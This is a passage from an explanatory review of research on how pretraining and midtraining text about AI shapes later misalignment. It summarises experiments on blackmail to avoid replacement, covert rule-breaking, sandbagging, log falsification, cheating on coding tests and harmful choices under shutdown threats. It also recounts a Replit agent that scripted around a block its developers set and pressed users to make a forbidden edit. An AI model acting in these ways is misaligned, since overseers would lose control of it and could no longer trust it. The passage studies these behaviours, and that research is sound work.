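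Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. The researchers trained 12 models for each version, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. They also tried WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a text is. Removing the examples it rated most harmful did not significantly change the rate.

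This is a problem for counting portrayals. All 5,900 examples were bad advice, so a count would treat them alike, yet removing some of them made the model worse. Weighting the examples by how harmful they look would not have helped much. Paulo and colleagues found that confident and plainly wrong advice tended to score higher, but these traits explained only part of the difference, and the researchers have no convincing theory of the rest.

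The scores also depended on the model. Rankings of car advice correlated at about 0.3 to 0.6 between models, and some correlations for career and educational advice were negative. Rankings from two copies of one model, trained from different random starting points, correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. If the same is true of AI portrayals, the documents that most affected Claude may differ from those that most affected Gemini, even if both were trained on the same web text.

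Applying this method to the blackmail case would take far more computation. Anthropic would have to score a large share of Claude's pretraining corpus against transcripts of blackmail, remove the highest-scoring documents and pretrain again. Paulo and colleagues could do 12 runs for each comparison because their whole training set was a few thousand short conversations. A smaller first step would be to score a random sample of the corpus, group it into safety essays and portrayals of hostile AIs, friendly AIs and human blackmailers, and compare the groups' total scores. If the portrayals of human blackmailers had a much higher total than the other groups, Anthropic would have good reason to doubt its explanation before starting a new pretraining run.

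## Testing AI portrayals in larger models with more later training

The experiments that altered pretraining text used small models with fairly simple post-training, so their results may not carry over to the models people use. The AI Futures Project gave the main reasons for doubt in 2025, when it answered critics who said that publishing a scenario about a hostile AI could help bring one about. It argued that post-training decides a model's values, that the known cases of self-fulfilling misalignment depend on unusually salient text, and that one more story among millions makes almost no difference. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a reader can accept one without the others.

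### What each claim would need

If post-training determines a model's values, models pretrained on different portrayals of AI should act alike after identical post-training of the kind large developers use. A proper test would also include situations that the post-training didn't cover. The group's evidence is less direct. It cites Claude's helpful manners and argues that faults such as sycophancy (flattering users) usually come from what post-training rewarded. A reader replied that chatbots that encourage people's delusions behave like flatterers in literature, such as Iago, who appear in pretraining text. Both accounts can explain sycophancy, so it doesn't show which is right.

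The group also cites a coding agent at the software company Replit that edited a file after its developers told it not to. When they blocked its access, it wrote a script to get around the block and then tried to talk users into making the edit. The group takes this as a sign that training on hard problems makes models pursue success above everything else. That may be right, but nobody compared the agent with a version without this training.

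Testing the claim about salience requires ordinary text at ordinary density. The group relies on Hu and colleagues, who added documents about reward hacking in a separate stage after pretraining and saw most of the effect disappear under realistic post-training. The group concedes in footnotes that text added this way might be easier to train away, and that a slight effect survived one kind of reinforcement learning. The filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues counts against the strong form of the claim. They removed ordinary web text scattered across the corpus, and the model that never read it still chose fewer misaligned options after post-training. But they removed 9% of the corpus, so the result is weak evidence about small amounts of text.

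The claim about one more story is easy to believe. In that filtering experiment, natural text about AI raised the misalignment rate by roughly 0.3 points per billion tokens before post-training. At that average, a 50,000-token scenario would add 0.000015 points, and ten thousand copies and discussions of that length would add 0.15. Some texts may have far more influence than the average. The AI Futures Project mentions an expert who worries more about documents that name a specific model, because a later model might identify with it, and suggests that this may be why xAI has had trouble correcting the personality of its assistant, Grok.

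However, this claim is about whether one author should publish, while a prevalence count adds up the stories of all authors. The stories can matter together even if each one is negligible. The group accepts this, saying that if the effect turned out to be important, developers should clean their training data or train on a million stories about AIs that cooperate with people.

### OpenAI's test in a larger model

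OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an experiment much closer to the conditions the AI Futures Project had in mind. The researchers used a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. After standard pretraining, they made three versions. They trained one on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about aligned AIs, from the set that Tice and colleagues had published, and another on the same number of documents about misaligned AIs. The third skipped this stage.

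In one aligned document, a film synopsis, an AI that checks another AI's code chooses to be open about what it finds. In a misaligned one, written as a news feature, an AI monitor stays silent about a security flaw. The researchers mixed in no ordinary text, so these documents made up a larger share of the training text than in the smaller models' continued pretraining, where they were half the tokens. If salience alone could produce a lasting effect, this design should have produced one.

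All three versions then went through reasoning post-training, which consisted of training on example solutions, then reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions with checkable answers. The researchers left out safety training so that it couldn't hide or amplify the effect of the documents. The finished models scored similarly on science and programming tests, so differences in general ability are unlikely to explain the results.

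| Tests after post-training | Aligned documents compared with misaligned documents | Either kind compared with no documents |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions from the original study | Aligned documents gave better scores, by a smaller margin than in the original | Aligned documents helped and misaligned documents hurt |
| Seven tests in chat | Similar on five, with one test favouring each kind | Equal or better on all seven |
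| Agentic tests | No significant difference on average | No significant difference on average |

On the multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the order the hypothesis predicts. OpenAI reports that models in the earlier study scored about 60% aligned after training on misaligned documents and 75% after training on aligned ones. Its own models all scored much higher, and their scores were closer together. The gap was narrower still on the textbook questions, which none of the documents covered. A larger model that reasons before answering may find it easier to identify the responsible option, which would leave less room for the documents to affect its score.

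The chat tests included compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, deception in conversations adapted from real ChatGPT traffic, removal of safety checks to improve efficiency, and a slightly adapted version of the blackmail scenario from Anthropic's study. The model trained on aligned documents behaved better in the blackmail scenario than the one trained on misaligned documents, but did worse on a benchmark of difficult trade-offs in fields such as health and law.

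More surprisingly, both models did at least as well as the one with no extra documents on every chat test, and substantially better on the trade-off benchmark and on blackmail. From Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail, one would expect adding text about misbehaving AIs to make it more common, but here it apparently made it less common. The comparison isn't exact, because these were synthetic documents added after pretraining, whereas Anthropic blames ordinary internet text. Anthropic's own models had also gone through safety training.

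The researchers suggest that both sets of documents made the subject of alignment more salient, however the AI in them behaved. The model might then learn good behaviour more efficiently during reinforcement learning, much as the models trained on 4chan posts were easier to correct. The experiment did not include a model trained on 340 million tokens about something else, so extra training on documents of any kind might also explain the gain.

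If the researchers are right about salience, the total amount of text about AI alignment would predict the results of these tests better than the ratio of hostile to friendly portrayals. Using the ratio assumes that the two kinds of document have opposite effects, but both pushed the model in the same direction.

The agentic tests gave the models tools and longer tasks. Some, from the evaluation group Apollo Research, looked for covert actions such as secretly breaking rules or underperforming on purpose. Others set coding problems that models could pass only by cheating, for example because the required running time was unachievable. The model trained on aligned documents did best on tests for colluding with other agents and falsifying logs, and worst on one about checking long documents. Averaged over all the tests, the three models were indistinguishable.

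Scores on every chat test except blackmail improved as reinforcement learning went on, although none of the training problems concerned safety. This fits the AI Futures Project's view that post-training matters more than pretraining text, but not its prediction that training on hard problems makes models seek power. However, blackmail is the test in which the model has most to gain from resisting its replacement. The researchers also warn that the documents might have made models better at recognising tests, which would improve scores without improving behaviour elsewhere.

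The result is best read as evidence about documents added late in training. OpenAI did not alter its model's pretraining text, which the researchers say might shape longer-lasting tendencies. They also say that 340 million tokens may have been too few. Since they describe only one run of each version, small differences on single tests could be due to chance.

### When later training works with the text

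Other evidence also suggests that post-training accounts for much of what users see. Tice and colleagues gave their questions to models from other developers. With no role in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 chose the misaligned option 17.3% and 15.2% of the time. The researchers' own unfiltered model, which was similar in size and used most of OLMo 3's post-training recipe, chose it 34.9% of the time. OLMo 3 therefore came close to the 13.2% of the model trained throughout on synthetic documents about aligned AIs, without training on any of those documents itself. OLMo 3 also went through reinforcement learning, which the researchers left out, but its pretraining data was different too, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

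Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show why it can be misleading to treat training text and post-training as competing influences. Between pretraining and alignment training, they trained models on synthetic documents about a specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its model should behave. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. The method also substantially reduced agentic misalignment.

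Suppose that two models are trained on the same conversations to refuse a risky request. One model's pretraining text said that such refusals are meant to protect users, and the other's said that they are meant to protect the company. The models will behave alike until protecting the company would harm a user. This invented example shows how pretraining text can matter even when post-training supplies every example of good conduct.

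*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* compares OpenAI's result with other work from 2026, in which documents about a model's constitution improved its conduct in unfamiliar agentic tests and the improvement could persist through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's post-training contained nothing about alignment for the documents to guide, which may help explain the conflicting results on durability. The content and quantity of the documents also differed between the studies, so this is only one possible reason.

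### Documents about compassion for animals

Studies of other values provide further evidence on how long the effect of text lasts. *Alignment midtraining for animals* compared two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been post-trained as an assistant. One copy was trained on roughly 3,000 synthetic documents, about 5.1 million tokens, that linked concern for animals with good results in fields such as business and research. The other was trained on a similar number of short questions and compassionate answers, but it learned only from the answers, which totaled just 190,000 tokens.

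The main test had 26 questions about situations that affect animals. Another model judged the answers on up to 13 criteria, such as whether they suggested a less harmful option. The researchers then continued training with ordinary example conversations unrelated to animals.

| Later ordinary conversations | Score after documents | Score after questions and answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
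| None | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

Training on five thousand conversations removed nearly all of the documents' advantage, though that is a tiny fraction of what a commercial model trains on. If the conversations averaged 200 tokens each, they would total a million tokens, a fifth of the document text. The researchers also used a learning rate a quarter as high for the conversations as for the documents.

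The compassion itself may have remained, since the comparison is with another model that had trained on compassionate text. In a separate experiment, the control model trained on documents about urban density instead and scored 44.8% on the animal questions, compared with 55.7% for the model trained on animal documents. The model trained on animal documents also showed more compassion for people, whom its documents never mentioned, and this gain was still significant after later training on conversations.

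Another experiment compared 5,400 documents stating that AI assistants naturally care about animals with 5,400 that argued for animal welfare without mentioning AI. The model trained on the documents about compassionate assistants became noticeably more compassionate, as one would expect if association with the model's own persona matters. Later training on example conversations greatly reduced the scores, but reinforcement learning that rewarded general helpfulness did not. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern for the documents in which Claude never hacks.

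The researchers note that Tice and colleagues found effects that survived example conversations. They suggest that the order of training may explain the difference, since their own experiments mostly added documents to a finished assistant rather than a base model. Order can't be the whole explanation, because their experiment on AI identity started from a base model. The amount of synthetic text may also matter, since the models in the earlier study's main experiments were trained on at least 500 million tokens of it, about a hundred times as much as the researchers used.

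### Documents about shared dependence

In *Teach reality, not ethics*, Northen and Wang (2026) tried to teach models that human welfare, living ecosystems and the continued operation of AI depend on one another. They had a language model rewrite 934 research papers as short accounts of decisions and their consequences, then mixed these with ordinary text to make about 12 million tokens of training data. They trained five open models that already behaved as assistants further on this mixture, then measured the models' choices under increasing pressure, from a neutral request to a threat of shutdown.

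In one test, the model had to meet a quota from a harmful source, a harmless source or both. The table gives the number of harmful decisions.

| Model | Before the documents | After the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 105 of 300 | 3 of 300 |
| Phi-4 | 52 of 300 | 6 of 300 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 11 of 300 | 0 of 297 |
| Qwen3 30B | 109 of 300 | 85 of 300 |

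A second test, with a fixed list of options, ranked the models differently. Phi-4 hardly improved, and Llama still chose a harmful option 64% of the time at the two highest levels of pressure, but Qwen3 30B improved almost completely. A researcher who used only one of these tests would draw the wrong conclusion about at least one model.

Northen and Wang also asked the Qwen3.6 model to act as a risk analyst deciding whether to finance building projects. Twenty-seven of the projects would do serious ecological damage, which the proposals described but never named. Without pressure, the original model declined 99% of these proposals and the trained model declined 74%. Under a threat of decommissioning for missing a financing target, the original model declined 16% and the trained model 72%. The original model often gave the target or the threat as its reason for approving.

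Northen and Wang excluded documents about what an AI does for people or nature, on the grounds that no real record of it exists yet. Someone counting hostile and friendly portrayals of AI would therefore have found almost nothing to score in their corpus, yet it changed how a model responded to a threat to its existence. What the text implied about the model's interests seems to be the more relevant feature.

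To check whether any careful writing about decisions would have the same effect, the researchers trained a smaller model on documents of similar length and style with the ecology removed. That model found the option that served everyone in 42.5% of 40 scenarios, compared with 55% before training and 82.5% after training on the ecological documents. OpenAI's experiment lacked this kind of control, though the control here covers only one model and one run. The Qwen3.6 model trained on the ecological documents also invented facts about a case more often, in about a quarter of the responses that the researchers checked, compared with about a sixth for the original model.

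The study provides no evidence that such effects last through further training, because Northen and Wang did not train the models further after adding the documents. They treat resistance to deliberate removal as out of scope and expect that no method would achieve it. The results show only that the new tendencies persist when a prompt pushes against them.

### A changed finding about harmless later training

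Developers and customers often train a finished model further on coding or other ordinary tasks. If this brought back tendencies learned in pretraining, a count of portrayals would help predict how a model might behave after such training, even if post-training had hidden the effect. Tice and colleagues reported such a return when they first posted their results on a forum for comments. After about 120 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python problems, the unfiltered model and the one trained on misaligned documents returned to roughly their misalignment rates from before post-training. The filtered model and the one trained on aligned documents stayed as they were or improved.

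In the February 2026 version of their paper, the researchers used 728 million tokens, about six times as many as before, in nearly 1.9 million conversations of a slightly different mixture. Throughout, the models kept roughly the rates they had at the end of post-training. The researchers say that they found no sign of the drift back towards pretraining that Ji and colleagues had reported, and they no longer trust the pattern in their first results.

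The newer finding deserves more weight because it rests on more data and because the researchers published it even though it contradicted their own earlier claim. It weakens the argument that post-training only covers up what a model learned about AIs in pretraining. It also weakens the argument that any later training will erase the benefit of aligned documents, since the models kept that benefit as well. Both results come from training on harmless tasks and from the same multiple-choice test, so neither shows how reasoning post-training on the scale OpenAI used would affect these models.

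### Harmful later training

Documents about aligned AIs did not protect models against emergent misalignment, the wider misbehaviour that can follow training on narrowly harmful answers. Tice and colleagues took four of their post-trained models: the unfiltered one, the filtered one, and the two whose training had included synthetic documents about misaligned or aligned AIs throughout. They trained each separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. They asked the models unrelated open questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and had GPT-4o judge the answers.

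All four models became broadly misaligned after training on each kind of harmful advice, and no pretraining corpus gave consistently better results. The model that had read billions of tokens about well-behaved AIs recommended absolute censorship after training on financial advice. Scores on the misalignment questions also rose substantially for every model. A low misalignment rate before the harmful training therefore did not predict how well a model would resist it.

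One reason may be that the bad advice resembles what a careless or malicious person would write, and every corpus in the study contained plenty of text by and about such people. Filtering out text about AI, or adding synthetic documents about it, did little to change what the models had learned about human advisers. Nobody has yet tested whether filtering or rewriting the human examples would make a model harder to corrupt in this way.
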